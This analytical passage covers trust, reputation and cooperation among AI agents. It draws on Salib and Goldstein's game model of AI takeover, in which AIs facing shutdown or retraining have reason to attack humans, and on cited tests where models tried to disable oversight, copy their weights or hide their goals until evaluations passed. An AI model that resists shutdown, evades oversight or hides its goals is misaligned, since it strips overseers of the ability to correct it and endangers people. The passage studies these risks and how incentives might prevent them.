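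These values add up to 1, so they rank the agents but don't estimate how often any of them keeps an agreement. B's 0.33 would shrink if a thousand honest peers joined the network, even if B had done nothing wrong. A therefore can't use it to decide whether to make the trade that gains 10 or loses 20. Shares also can't be negative, so a partner that has cheated A gets the same share from A as a stranger. Since a closed circle of peers could keep passing trust among themselves, the full algorithm reserves some trust for peers that its operators have vouched for in advance.

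### Inability and bad faith

The scores described so far don't distinguish a partner that couldn't deliver from one that chose not to. In Mayer's three-part model, ability is having the skills and means to do the job. Integrity is holding to principles the other party accepts, such as keeping one's word. Benevolence is wishing the other party well for reasons other than profit.

Suppose D and E have each kept eight agreements with A and broken two, so both score 0.75. D broke its two because its servers went down, whereas E sold the promised processing time to a higher bidder. A could keep separate scores for ability and good faith. D was able to deliver in eight of its ten deals and delivered in all eight, so it gets 0.75 for ability and 9/10 for good faith. E was able to deliver in all ten and chose to in eight, so it gets 11/12 for ability and 0.75 for good faith.

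This affects how A should protect itself. D's servers are no more likely to fail when a breach would be profitable, so A can ask D to keep a spare, or A can buy some of its processing time elsewhere. E is likely to fail when a breach is most profitable, so 0.75 is probably too high for a large order, and A should ask for a deposit. A often sees only that nothing arrived, and E has an incentive to blame its servers. Independent records of when the servers were running would help A check that excuse.

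Good faith in this sense is integrity. Benevolence mostly shows in matters the agreement doesn't cover, as when a seller warns A that A has ordered the wrong thing. To judge benevolence, A would therefore need a different kind of record.

There is some evidence that existing AI agents can be incompetent without acting in bad faith. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The worst tenth still averaged 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for reasoning. Their most common faults were low effort and self-promotion. The judge's scores had almost no correlation with upvotes, so upvotes would have been a poor substitute. But an agent that had little to gain by cheating on Moltbook might behave differently in a trade.

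### Taddeo's account of e-trust

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo describes what she calls e-trust, or trust in digital settings. She focuses on artificial agents that are fully rational and have no mental states, so they trust only when it benefits them. Such an agent calculates how often a potential partner has succeeded at similar tasks and compares that rate with a threshold. The threshold must at least be high enough that relying on the partner is no worse than doing the task alone, and Taddeo sets it above the average performance of the agents in the system.

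A threshold above the average is odd for a trader because it can rule out profitable partners. If every agent keeps either 98 or 99 agreements in a hundred, those that keep 98 fail the test, although A would gain an average of 9.4 from the earlier trade with one of them. A threshold based on the stakes, such as 2/3 for that trade, would accept them.

Taddeo defines trustworthiness relative to a particular kind of goal. For example, an agent may be good at collecting data about a user's purchases but bad at keeping the data private. Other agents don't trust an agent with no relevant record, though they may still deal with it, as Crusoe and Friday do with each other at first. The record can come from dealings with anyone, so one agent can trust another the first time they meet.

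Her most unusual claim is that trust is a property of a relation. If P(A, B, g) means that A buys a good g from B, then trust is T(P(A, B, g)), which describes how the purchase takes place. She argues that if trust were simply a relation between A and B, anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut.

This argument works only against accounts that leave out what A trusts B to do. Kearns (2022) notes in *Contextual Trust* that philosophers usually include this, and he adds the circumstances. He used to lend his car to a friend who had just got an American licence, until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive alone in the suburbs. A could do the same by keeping a separate record for each kind of task and setting, but each record would be shorter, since ten deals spread evenly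 over five kinds of task leave only two of each.

Taddeo is more persuasive about what trust does. If agent A trusts another agent, it can hand over a task without supervising it, which saves time and energy. This fits the idea of trust as willingness to be vulnerable, since A is exposed when it doesn't check. She measures the level of trust as *y* = (1 − 2*x*)³, where *x* is the share of its resources that A still uses. Trust is 1 if A uses none, 0.51 if it uses a tenth, and 0 if it uses half. Negative values mean distrust, which reaches −1 when A uses all its resources. Taddeo doesn't derive the curve from data, and she allows other odd powers for friendlier or more hostile settings, so the exact values mean little.

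An agent may also supervise its partner less for reasons unrelated to that partner. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026), which also treats trust as a way to reduce checking, points out that a battery-powered vehicle will allocate resources to checking differently from a service in a data centre. The vehicle might check less often just to save its battery, and Taddeo's curve would then overstate its trust in its partner.

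### Whether reliability is a moral quality

One view is that a reliability score measures nothing moral. Kearns describes the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. We may feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down, but only disappointed if we were merely relying on them. When we trust people, we think they ought to do what we expect, whereas a score of 0.75 is only a prediction. We could give the same score to a weather forecast that is right three days in four, and we wouldn't feel betrayed when it was wrong.

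Burgess willingly leaves morality out of his account, calling the morality of trust "something of a smokescreen" for its practical function. He treats culpability as a separate, subjective judgement that humans make about good or bad intent. He also says that when a provider breaks a promise, the agent that relied on it has only its own policy to blame, because it could have arranged another supplier. This is useful advice for a buyer, but it doesn't allow us to say that E did something wrong when it sold A's processing time to someone else.

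In a trade-based ethics, keeping agreements is a large part of what morality asks, so a record of kept agreements is also a record of moral conduct. Gauthier's constrained maximizer differs from a straightforward maximizer in what it does when it could gain by cheating, and a score could measure that behavior. People often judge each other's honesty in much the same way, by what someone did when they could have got away with cheating.

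I find the second answer convincing for a good-faith score based on deals in which the partner was tempted to cheat. I find it much less convincing for an overall score, because a power cut can lower that score and a long run of easy promises can raise it. Even from a good-faith score, A can't tell why B resisted temptation. B may have done so every time only to protect its score, in which case A should expect B to cheat in their last deal.

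People also trust each other in ways that a score would rule out. Kearns mentions shop owners who hire former petty criminals to draw them back into the moral community, without evidence that they are reliable. A trader that strictly followed its scores would turn them away. Strict refusal also makes bad agents harder to detect, as Chard and colleagues found in a simulation that included agents that always gave wrong answers. When agents chose their partners at random, Cairn identified these bad agents perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy) of 1.00. When agents dealt only with partners that already had good scores, the F1 score fell to 0.07, because nobody dealt with the suspects and no new evidence came in. Small trial deals would continue to provide evidence and give a partner with a bad record a chance to regain trust.

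None of these scores depends on what an agreement is for. If A and B agree to attack D and divide its resources, and both do as they promised, both their scores rise.

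## Peacefulness: what a partner may do with its gains

A also has to judge B's peacefulness, which is how unlikely B is to use its resources, including its earnings, to attack or coerce others. B could have a perfect score for good faith and still use them this way.

### When to refuse a profitable trade

Suppose A would gain 10 from a trade that B is certain to honour. The trade also gives B resources that raise the chance of B attacking A by one percentage point, and A would lose 1,500 in an attack. The added risk means an average loss of 0.01 × 1,500 = 15, so A would be worse off by 5 and should refuse the trade. A should accept only if the trade raises the chance of an attack by less than 10/1,500, or two-thirds of a percentage point.

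This calculation depends on how much the trade would change the risk that B attacks, not on how dangerous B already is. If B has a 5% chance of attacking no matter what A does, A can't lower it by turning B away, and may as well sell B something that would be useless in an attack. Selling to a more peaceful partner could add more risk if that partner wants to buy weapons. A might also bring the added risk below the limit by changing the terms, such as selling a vaccine formula instead of processing time, or charging more so that B keeps less of the gain.

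Refusing achieves less when B has other suppliers. If B has an 80% chance of buying the same goods elsewhere, A's refusal lowers the risk of attack by only 0.2 percentage points. This reduces A's expected loss by 3, so A is still 7 better off selling. Every other supplier can reason the same way, so B gets the goods. Self-interest is also a poor guide when an attack would hurt many agents. If A and nine others would share the loss of 1,500 equally, the sale adds only 1.5 to A's expected loss, so A sells, although the group's expected loss rises by 15 and A gains only 10. To keep the goods from B, suppliers would have to refuse together, as states do in an embargo.

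### Trading with a possible enemy

The political scientist Joanne Gowa applied similar reasoning to states in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes a country richer and frees resources for its armed forces, so trading with an ally improves a state's security and trading with an adversary harms it. Gowa therefore expected freer trade between allies. If B used its gains to defend A, and this lowered the chance of an attack by one percentage point, the trade above would be worth 25 to A instead of −5.

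Her argument complicates the popular idea that trade brings peace. There is a good deal of evidence for that idea, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* collects some of it. In a 1999 review of the research, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies that linked trade with peace as studies that found the opposite. Saumitra Jha found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. But if governments mostly trade with countries they don't expect to fight, trade and peace would go together even if trade prevented no wars. Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem in an experiment by choosing at random which Israelis could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks. Those chosen were more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about voters, but it doesn't show what two armed powers would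 do.

Trade can also change which side is stronger. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how such a change can start a war that leaves both sides worse off. Suppose A and B are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy resources worth 20 and leave the rest to the winner. If both are equally likely to win, each can expect 40 from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40.

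Now suppose B is growing and will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. It could then expect 72 from fighting and would accept no less in peace, so A would get at most 28. Unless A can collect enough in the meantime, it does better to attack now and expect 40. B might offer to take only 55 once it is strong, which would leave A with 45 and both of them better off than in a war today. But B could still demand 72 when the time came. Without a promise, A would wait only if B's chance of winning would rise to 75% or less.

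A constrained maximizer would keep the promise even then, if A could recognise it as a constrained maximizer. A couldn't tell whether B is one from B's record of paying for processing time alone.

### Gauthier's proviso

To keep agents from attacking each other, Gauthier relied on agreements and also limited what agents may do before they bargain. Under this limit, a proviso he adapted from John Locke, an agent may not better its own position by worsening another's, but it may worsen another's position if it must to avoid worsening its own. Roughly, an agent worsens another's position if it leaves the other worse off than if the agent had not existed.

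Say A's servers earn it 10 a day. B disables them and offers to restore them for a fee of 4 a day. If A accepts, it is 6 a day better off than with no servers, but 4 a day worse off than it would have been without B. The proviso uses the second comparison, so B has to restore the servers before it can bargain fairly with A. If a storm had disabled them, B could have charged for the repair.

B gives up 4 a day by obeying the proviso. Gauthier argues that a self-interested agent would still obey it because constrained maximizers refuse to cooperate with agents that coerce them. An agent known to make concessions to end harm also gives others a reason to harm it. But A loses 6 a day by refusing, for as long as its servers are down, and a patient or powerful B could wait until A gave in. The refusal is much more effective if B needs A's cooperation for something else.

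Under the exception for avoiding harm to oneself, an agent that expects an attack could claim that it has to strike first, and its opponent could claim the same. The proviso also restrains agents only towards those they want to cooperate with, so it does not protect anyone with nothing to trade.

### The conflict between humans and AIs

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, analyse this kind of mutual fear in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AIs that pursue goals partly in conflict with ours, can anticipate other agents' decisions, and are moderately powerful. Humans could easily control a weaker system, and a much stronger one would have little to fear from humans.

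Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company that could have an AI sharing 80% of its goals has good reason to shut down or retrain one that shares 40%. The existing AI would then achieve little or nothing of what it wants, so it has reason to resist. Since governments would side with the company, the AI also has reason to disable anyone who might help enforce the shutdown, possibly all of humanity.

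Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, and for humans it includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. The payoffs are as follows, with the AIs' first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
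| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The exact figures don't matter, but their order reflects some assumptions. A successful attacker takes resources that the other side would have used. Fighting destroys some of what there is to win, and destroys the most when both sides attack. Striking first is better than having to defend. The two sides together get 6,000 in peace and only 2,000 if both attack, yet each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

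This is a prisoner's dilemma like the donation game, but direct reciprocity can't solve it, because the loser of an all-out attack is unable to retaliate in the next round. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help either, since they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be closer to Chicken, or to a game in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

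### Promises of good treatment

Humans might try to reassure the AIs by giving them a legal right not to be deleted or have their goals changed. Companies could still make the AIs work almost entirely for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The game then becomes:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

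If humans exploit the AIs, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking. If the AIs obey, humans get 3,500 by exploiting them and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so there is a kind of peace. But if humans stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

The arrangement also depends on the starting figures. It gives the AIs part of the 5,000 that humans would have got from a one-sided attack. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so the gain from attacking must exceed 4,000. If it were only 3,999, the promise would fail because no division could satisfy both sides, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

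Even with favourable figures, the AIs may not believe the promise. Humans have to give something up for every improvement in the AIs' treatment, so they have a lasting motive to withdraw it. Humans who expect the AIs to grow stronger also have the motive Fearon described, to strike while they still can. If the AIs expect humans to do either, they are back in the first game and should attack.

### Contract, property and tort rights

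Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue those who wrongfully harm them, all of which companies already have. Their main reason is that trade creates value, whereas a right to good treatment mostly moves value from humans to AIs.

Contracts make trade possible by reducing what a party can gain by cheating. In one example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If one takes the goods or money and gives nothing in return, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the victim can sue, damages and legal costs leave each party with 2. Cheating then yields 2 instead of 5, so both prefer to perform.

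A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But humans and AIs could make ordinary contracts, such as exchanging computing time for a new vaccine. Property rights would prevent an AI's owner from taking its earnings, and tort rights would prevent people from demanding good terms by threatening to destroy the AI. The article gives the Portuguese Inquisition as a warning. It seized its victims' assets, which gave it a reason to pursue rich merchants. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower.

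Each round of successful trade earns each side 3, while a one-sided attack earns the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade. If both expect to trade for at least that long, neither does better by attacking a peaceful partner, and humans have a selfish reason to keep respecting the AIs' rights.

This calculation makes peace look easier than it would be. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whenever it attacks. An AI that had already earned 4,000 by trading would therefore lose all of that by attacking, but a real attacker would probably keep much of what it had earned. The article's appendix has a shorter example, in which each round of trade pays 4 and a one-sided attack pays 10. Trading for three rounds earns 12, which is more than 10, but an AI that kept its 8 from the first two rounds and attacked in the third would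 finish with 18. If attackers keep their earnings, past trade gives them no reason for restraint, so peace would require both sides always to expect another 1,667 rounds.

The model also leaves out impatience and the possibility that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein expect that including impatience would generally just increase the number of rounds required, but that is true only if the impatience is very mild. As in the repeated donation game, trade is worth 3/(1 − *w*) on average, where *w* is the chance of another round. This exceeds 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trade is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. Peace could hold with up to about a 20% chance a year that trade will end if rounds are daily, but only about 0.7% if they are monthly. These limits would be looser if the gains from each round grew, as the article suggests they might when AIs become more capable.

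Finally, each side needs some confidence in the other, because an agent that trades while its partner attacks gets nothing. If future trade is worth 10,000 to the AIs, they should trade as long as they think there is more than a one in six chance that humans will too. If it is worth only 5,001, they need to be more than 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains possible even with these rights, and they hope that the law will help each side predict that the other will cooperate.

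### Why reputation might not be enough

Daniel Filan, in episode 44 of his podcast AXRP, asked Salib why humans and AIs would need contracts when people already rely so much on reputation. Most of what we buy comes from companies that want to sell to us again. Suing them would usually cost more than the purchase was worth, but customers can complain in public. Filan thought reputation might work well for the small, repeated trades Salib has in mind.

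Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but said that reputation builds on law. If an AI earned money and its owner emptied its account, the owner would only be taking what already belonged to him. Salib cited Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, which describes communities that cooperate without relying on courts, but he thought these tend to be small and close-knit, with the same people dealing with each other repeatedly. Strangers need more than reputation. A buyer who spends $6,000 on a home battery from an unfamiliar seller on Amazon can check the seller's ratings, but can also sue if the battery never arrives.

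This answer works well for broken contracts. It is less helpful for attacks, because a side that can destroy the courts can also destroy everyone who might think badly of it. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the loss of future trade deters an attack, since neither a lawsuit nor a bad reputation would punish it.

Reputation could do more if there were many separate agents. If B attacked A, C and D could refuse to do business with B. Salib and Goldstein treat the AIs as one player partly because millions of copies of a system with the same goals might act together, which would leave few independent witnesses.

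### When seizing pays more than trading

Salib and Goldstein's argument fails if humans run out of things to offer. AIs might first trade with humans for resources such as land or computers, but only until humans had sold them all. After that, trade would continue only if human labour were worth something to the AIs.

Trading with people could benefit AIs even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In the article's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant would take an hour but charge $300, so she saves $200 by hiring one. An AI whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for mathematics.

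Whether an AI would rather hire people or take from them depends largely on what it is short of. People don't need advanced computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. They do need energy, and an AI short of energy might prefer to take theirs and let them starve. Filan added that wages might be too low to live on, and that explaining a job to a human might be more trouble than doing it. Salib accepted that both could happen. If a person's work saves an AI $6 a day but keeping that person alive costs $10 a day, trade can't support the worker, even though the work is useful.

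Comparative advantage also shows only that trading can be better than not trading. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, but we can't infer from this what she would do if she could take the accountant's house without any risk. An AI doesn't need to be all-powerful to face a similar choice. If a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources and the AIs had a 95% chance of winning the rest, they could expect 76 from fighting. They would keep the peace only if they got at least that much, which leaves humans at most 24. If peaceful trade raised the total to 120, humans could keep up to 44. Humans may therefore lose most of their bargaining power well before peace breaks down.

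Filan also worried that trade would make the AIs better at fighting. A person might send an AI some processors in return for medical help, and the AI might prepare for war before it had to deliver. Since AIs are probably easier to improve than people, both sides might foresee a day when the AIs could take everything, and each would then have a reason to attack first. Salib advised being "medium worried". He agreed that if both sides can predict when a war will come, they have reason to start it now, but he thinks such predictions are difficult. He also pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources but mostly buys its coffee, because even an easy war costs more than trade.

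This works only if neither side is sure that trade will soon stop being worthwhile. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid investigating the question, or at least avoid telling the AIs the answer. Salib still thought that knowing more would probably help, since people could use the knowledge to shape what happens. But research that settled the question could end a peace that depends on uncertainty.

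Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties to keep the AIs from becoming too powerful. The law could forbid them to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, because by the time the AI did any harm, it might be too late to punish it. AIs with property and contracts would have some reason to comply because they would have something to lose. Humans could also discourage an attack, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if the AIs tried to take over.

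They conclude that where these rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. In their model, moderately powerful AIs without rights will almost certainly attack, so at worst the rights delay a war and make it more destructive. If AIs without rights would often have stayed peaceful, the rights do less good, and the danger of helping the AIs become stronger matters more.

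### Judging peacefulness before an agent is strong

In this model, the AIs are peaceful because they gain more from trade than from war, and they would stop being peaceful if that changed. A would like to know whether B would still refrain from attacking if it could gain more by attacking. B's past behaviour may be little help, because an agent too weak to win a war has a good reason not to start one, whatever its intentions.

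Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be peaceful or to be waiting for a chance to attack. If every waiting agent behaves well until it is strong, years of good behaviour don't change those odds. If half of the waiting agents would have revealed their intentions by now, the chance that B is peaceful rises to two-thirds. A formula that counted each quiet year as a success, like the Beta formula for kept agreements, would soon give B a score close to 1.

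Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, which an AI system may use to hide its goals. In tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, Alexander Meinke and colleagues told systems that developers would replace them with ones that had different goals. Some of the systems tried to disable their oversight or to copy what they believed to be their own weights to another server. When Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a misaligned version of Claude, it reasoned that it should hide its true goal until it had passed all its evaluations.

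A could learn more by offering B terms that only a peaceful agent would accept. Suppose access to A's market is worth 20 to B, and A requires B to open its records to inspectors. A peaceful agent loses 5 by being inspected, so it gains 15 overall by agreeing. An agent secretly preparing an attack that it values at 50 would have to give up the attack, so it would refuse. Some duties that Salib and Goldstein suggest could work this way, such as logging what computing power is used for and giving regulators copies of an AI's weights. They also oppose broad privacy rights for AIs, which could let AIs develop new capabilities in secret. Inspection wouldn't reveal an agent that has no plans yet but would attack if it became strong enough, so A would have to keep inspecting.

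Restraint is more convincing when it comes from the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein use this point to argue for giving AIs rights early, while humans could still take everything the AIs produce. Because humans would be giving up something valuable, the AIs would have more reason to believe that humans meant to cooperate. A can look for similar evidence in how B has treated agents weaker than itself, since B has probably dealt with some even if it is weaker than A. If B could easily have seized C's resources but kept trading with C instead, that is better evidence of peacefulness than years of peace with a stronger neighbour. The evidence is stronger still if B had no reason to fear that anyone would find out or defend C.

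## How reputation sustains cooperation among strangers

An agent has a reason to treat another well, even if the two will never meet again, when other agents judge it by how it behaved. This is indirect reciprocity, and it takes four steps. Suppose A gives B an hour of processing time. For A to get anything back, someone must see the gift or hear about it from B, and then judge whether A did well. That judgement must reach C, who has never dealt with A, and C must act on it by giving A an hour in turn.

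Economists studied this kind of community enforcement before Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund built an evolutionary model of it, according to *Stern-Judging*, a paper on one rule for judging conduct.

### How often agents must know each other's reputations

Suppose a population contains two kinds of agent. Cheats never give. Discriminators give unless they know that their partner is a cheat. Let *q* be the chance that an agent knows its partner's reputation. A discriminator that meets a cheat then withholds with probability *q* and gives by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. If both partners decide whether to give, the row agent earns the following on average, as in the payoffs set out in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*:

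| | Meets a discriminator | Meets a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | *b* − *c* | −(1 − *q*)*c* |
| **Cheat** | (1 − *q*)*b* | 0 |

When nearly everyone is a discriminator, only the first column matters. Cheating doesn't pay as long as *b* − *c* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to

*q* > *c*/*b*.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) includes indirect reciprocity, or cooperation based on reputation, as one of its five rules. If the helper loses *c* = 1 and the recipient gains *b* = 3, cooperation can last only when the probability *q* of knowing a partner's reputation is more than a third. Among discriminators, who help everyone except known cheats, a discriminator earns 2 and a cheat earns 1.5 at *q* = 0.5, but at *q* = 0.2 the cheat earns 2.4.

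In direct reciprocity, the chance of another round, *w*, had to be at least *c*/*b*. Among strangers, suppose that an agent A that withholds a gift can lose only the next gift it would have received. A loses that gift only if there is another round and its new partner knows what it did. Its average loss is therefore *wqb*, so *wq* has to be at least *c*/*b*. This raises the required *q* from 0.33 to 0.37 at *w* = 0.9, and to 0.67 at *w* = 0.5.

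Discriminators must also be common enough to do better than cheats. They need to make up more than half the population at *q* = 0.5, and more than an eighth at *q* = 0.8. In a population made up only of cheats, a good reputation brings no benefit because nobody gives to anyone. Sigmund (2012) argues more generally that striving for a good image would make little sense if everyone received the same treatment.

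Some acts are also more likely to be discovered than others. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models agents whose public acts always affect their reputations and whose private acts do so only occasionally. If others learn of a private gift a fifth of the time, and a good reputation is worth 3, A gives up 1 to make the gift and gains 0.6 on average. A self-interested agent would therefore give only in public.

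### Why judging acts alone fails

The calculation so far assumes that a discriminator keeps its good name after refusing to help a cheat. This assumption fails under image scoring, the simplest rule for judging conduct, which approves of every gift and disapproves of every refusal, whoever the recipient is. If A refuses to help a known cheat, it saves 1 but loses its good name, and with it the next gift of 3. That leaves A 2 worse off than if it had helped.

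Any agent that wants to keep a good reputation may decide to help cheats, because refusing them could damage it. If every agent does this, cheats receive as much help as anyone else, and agents no longer have a reason to earn a good reputation. If A refuses a cheat on principle and gets a bad reputation for it, D may refuse to help A, and E may then refuse to help D. One cheat can set off a long series of refusals among agents that have done nothing wrong.

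Observers can avoid this by also considering the recipient's reputation. Simple standing and stern judging both do so, but they disagree about agents that help cheats:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Withholds from a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Gives to a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
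| Withholds from a bad recipient | bad | good | good |
| **Donor's gain from refusing a cheat** | −2 | 1 | 4 |

Under simple standing, A keeps its good reputation whether or not it helps the cheat, so refusing saves it 1. Under stern judging, A would lose its good reputation by helping, so refusing also protects the next gift of 3.

Observers could also take the donor's own reputation into account. Donor and recipient can each have a good or bad reputation, which makes four situations. For each situation, a community's norm specifies what the donor should do and how to judge each of the donor's two possible actions. That makes 12 yes-or-no choices, and so 4,096 possible norms. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, only eight of them sustain cooperation and resist both unconditional cheats and rare agents with any other strategy.

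Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe four principles shared by the leading eight norms. Good agents help each other and keep their good names by doing so. An agent that refuses to help a good one gets a bad name. A good agent may refuse to help a bad one without losing its good name. A bad agent can recover its good name by helping a good one. The norms differ only in how they judge a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps another bad one, and a bad agent that refuses to help another bad one. Each of these three judgements can be good or bad, which gives eight norms. People mostly seem to follow the four principles, though the evidence is mixed on whether they regard a good agent's refusal to help a bad one as justified.

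Mistakes make all eight harder to sustain. Let *μ* be the chance that the community records the wrong reputation, *e* the chance that an agent fails to deliver a gift it meant to give, and *d* the chance that others mistake a refusal for a gift. Both simple standing and stern judging are stable only if

*b*/*c* > 1/[(1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)].

If each kind of mistake happens 10% of the time, *b* has to be more than 1.54 times *c*. At 25%, it has to be more than 3.56 times *c*, so our traders, with a ratio of 3, would stop giving. Glynatsi and colleagues find that a third norm, called staying, tolerates the widest range of errors. Under staying, an agent's reputation doesn't change when it deals with a recipient who has a bad reputation, whatever the agent does.

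Stern judging has done best in many evolutionary simulations, perhaps because agents that depart from it lose more. It is a harsh moral rule, because the shop owners who hired former petty criminals would lose their own good reputations, whereas simple standing would let them keep theirs. The choice between the two norms also depends on how well the observers agree.

### When observers disagree

The standard analysis of the leading eight assumes that everyone has the same opinion of every agent, even when that opinion is mistaken. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* discusses private judgment, where one observer's mistake can start a disagreement that spreads.

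Suppose B cheats someone, and C sees it but D doesn't. When A later refuses to help B, C thinks A was right to refuse a cheat. D thinks B is honest, so it judges A to be bad. C then helps A. Under stern judging, D now judges C to be bad for helping a bad agent. Because D missed one event, it disagrees with C about A, B and C itself. Under simple standing, D would still think well of C, because helping is always good under that norm.

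Judging whether a refusal was justified also takes more information than judging a gift. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) points out that in earlier models, agents could act without knowing their partners' reputations, but observers had complete information. When the members of a community judge one another, the same agents both act and observe, so an agent that lacks information when it acts may also lack it when it judges.

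Private disagreements can eventually split a population into groups that think well of their own members and badly of everyone else. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes graded scores as a remedy. If D gives A 5 points and helps anyone with at least 1, one misunderstood refusal lowers A to 4 and D still helps. With only two labels, the same mistake would turn A from good to bad. The numerical trust scores described earlier have this advantage, although they don't reflect whether a broken agreement was a justified response to a cheat.

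Another remedy is for agents to talk to each other, so that more of them base their judgements on the same reports.

### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip could support indirect reciprocity among agents built on large language models. The agents played a repeated donation game in which no pair met more than once, so nobody could repay a gift directly. Each agent alternated between donor and recipient and was told to pursue its own long-term reward. Only the two partners saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to criticism, and later donors could read these messages before deciding whether to give.

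Game theory predicts no giving at all without gossip. With gossip, giving can be stable if the game has no known end and agents value the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the present one. It isn't guaranteed, because universal refusal remains stable too. The results for the game with no known end were:

| Model | Gave without gossip | Gave with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 0% | 100% |
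| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat mode) | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These are averages of five runs, and the lowest three figures in the last column have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (o4-mini, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek in reasoning mode) followed the theory most closely. None of them gave when there was no gossip. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept giving although it no longer served their interests. The reasoning models also criticised donors that refused, whereas the chat models mostly made neutral comments.

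Part of the benefit came from using words. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, and didn't tell the agents which number meant approval, cooperation fell sharply. Even after the researchers explained the numbers, several models still did worse than with gossip. An agent that reads "refused, but only because the other had cheated" can apply something like the standing norm, which it couldn't do from a 0 alone.

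The agents also learned to refuse a newcomer that never gave anything, and in most cases they earned more than two newcomers that spread false gossip. The agents didn't know when the game would stop, but the reported scores imply that each agent decided only four times whether to give, which left little time for disagreements to spread.

### Reputation compared with repetition, mediation and contracts

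*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with three other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. With repetition, an agent kept the same partner, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another round. With reputation, the agent got new partners each round and saw what they had done in their last three rounds. In a fuller version, it also saw what those partners' earlier partners had done.

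Mediation let agents have a third party act for them according to a plan that everyone knew in advance. In the donation game, the mediator might give on behalf of both agents if both delegated, but withhold on behalf of an agent that delegated alone, so nobody who delegated could be exploited. Contracts let agents agree on payments that depended on what each did. If an agent had to pay its partner 2 for withholding a gift, it would lose 2 to save 1. The models themselves proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on them.

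The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about paying into a common fund, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, players name prices and can gain by slightly undercutting each other. The models were told to maximise their own points, and they made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

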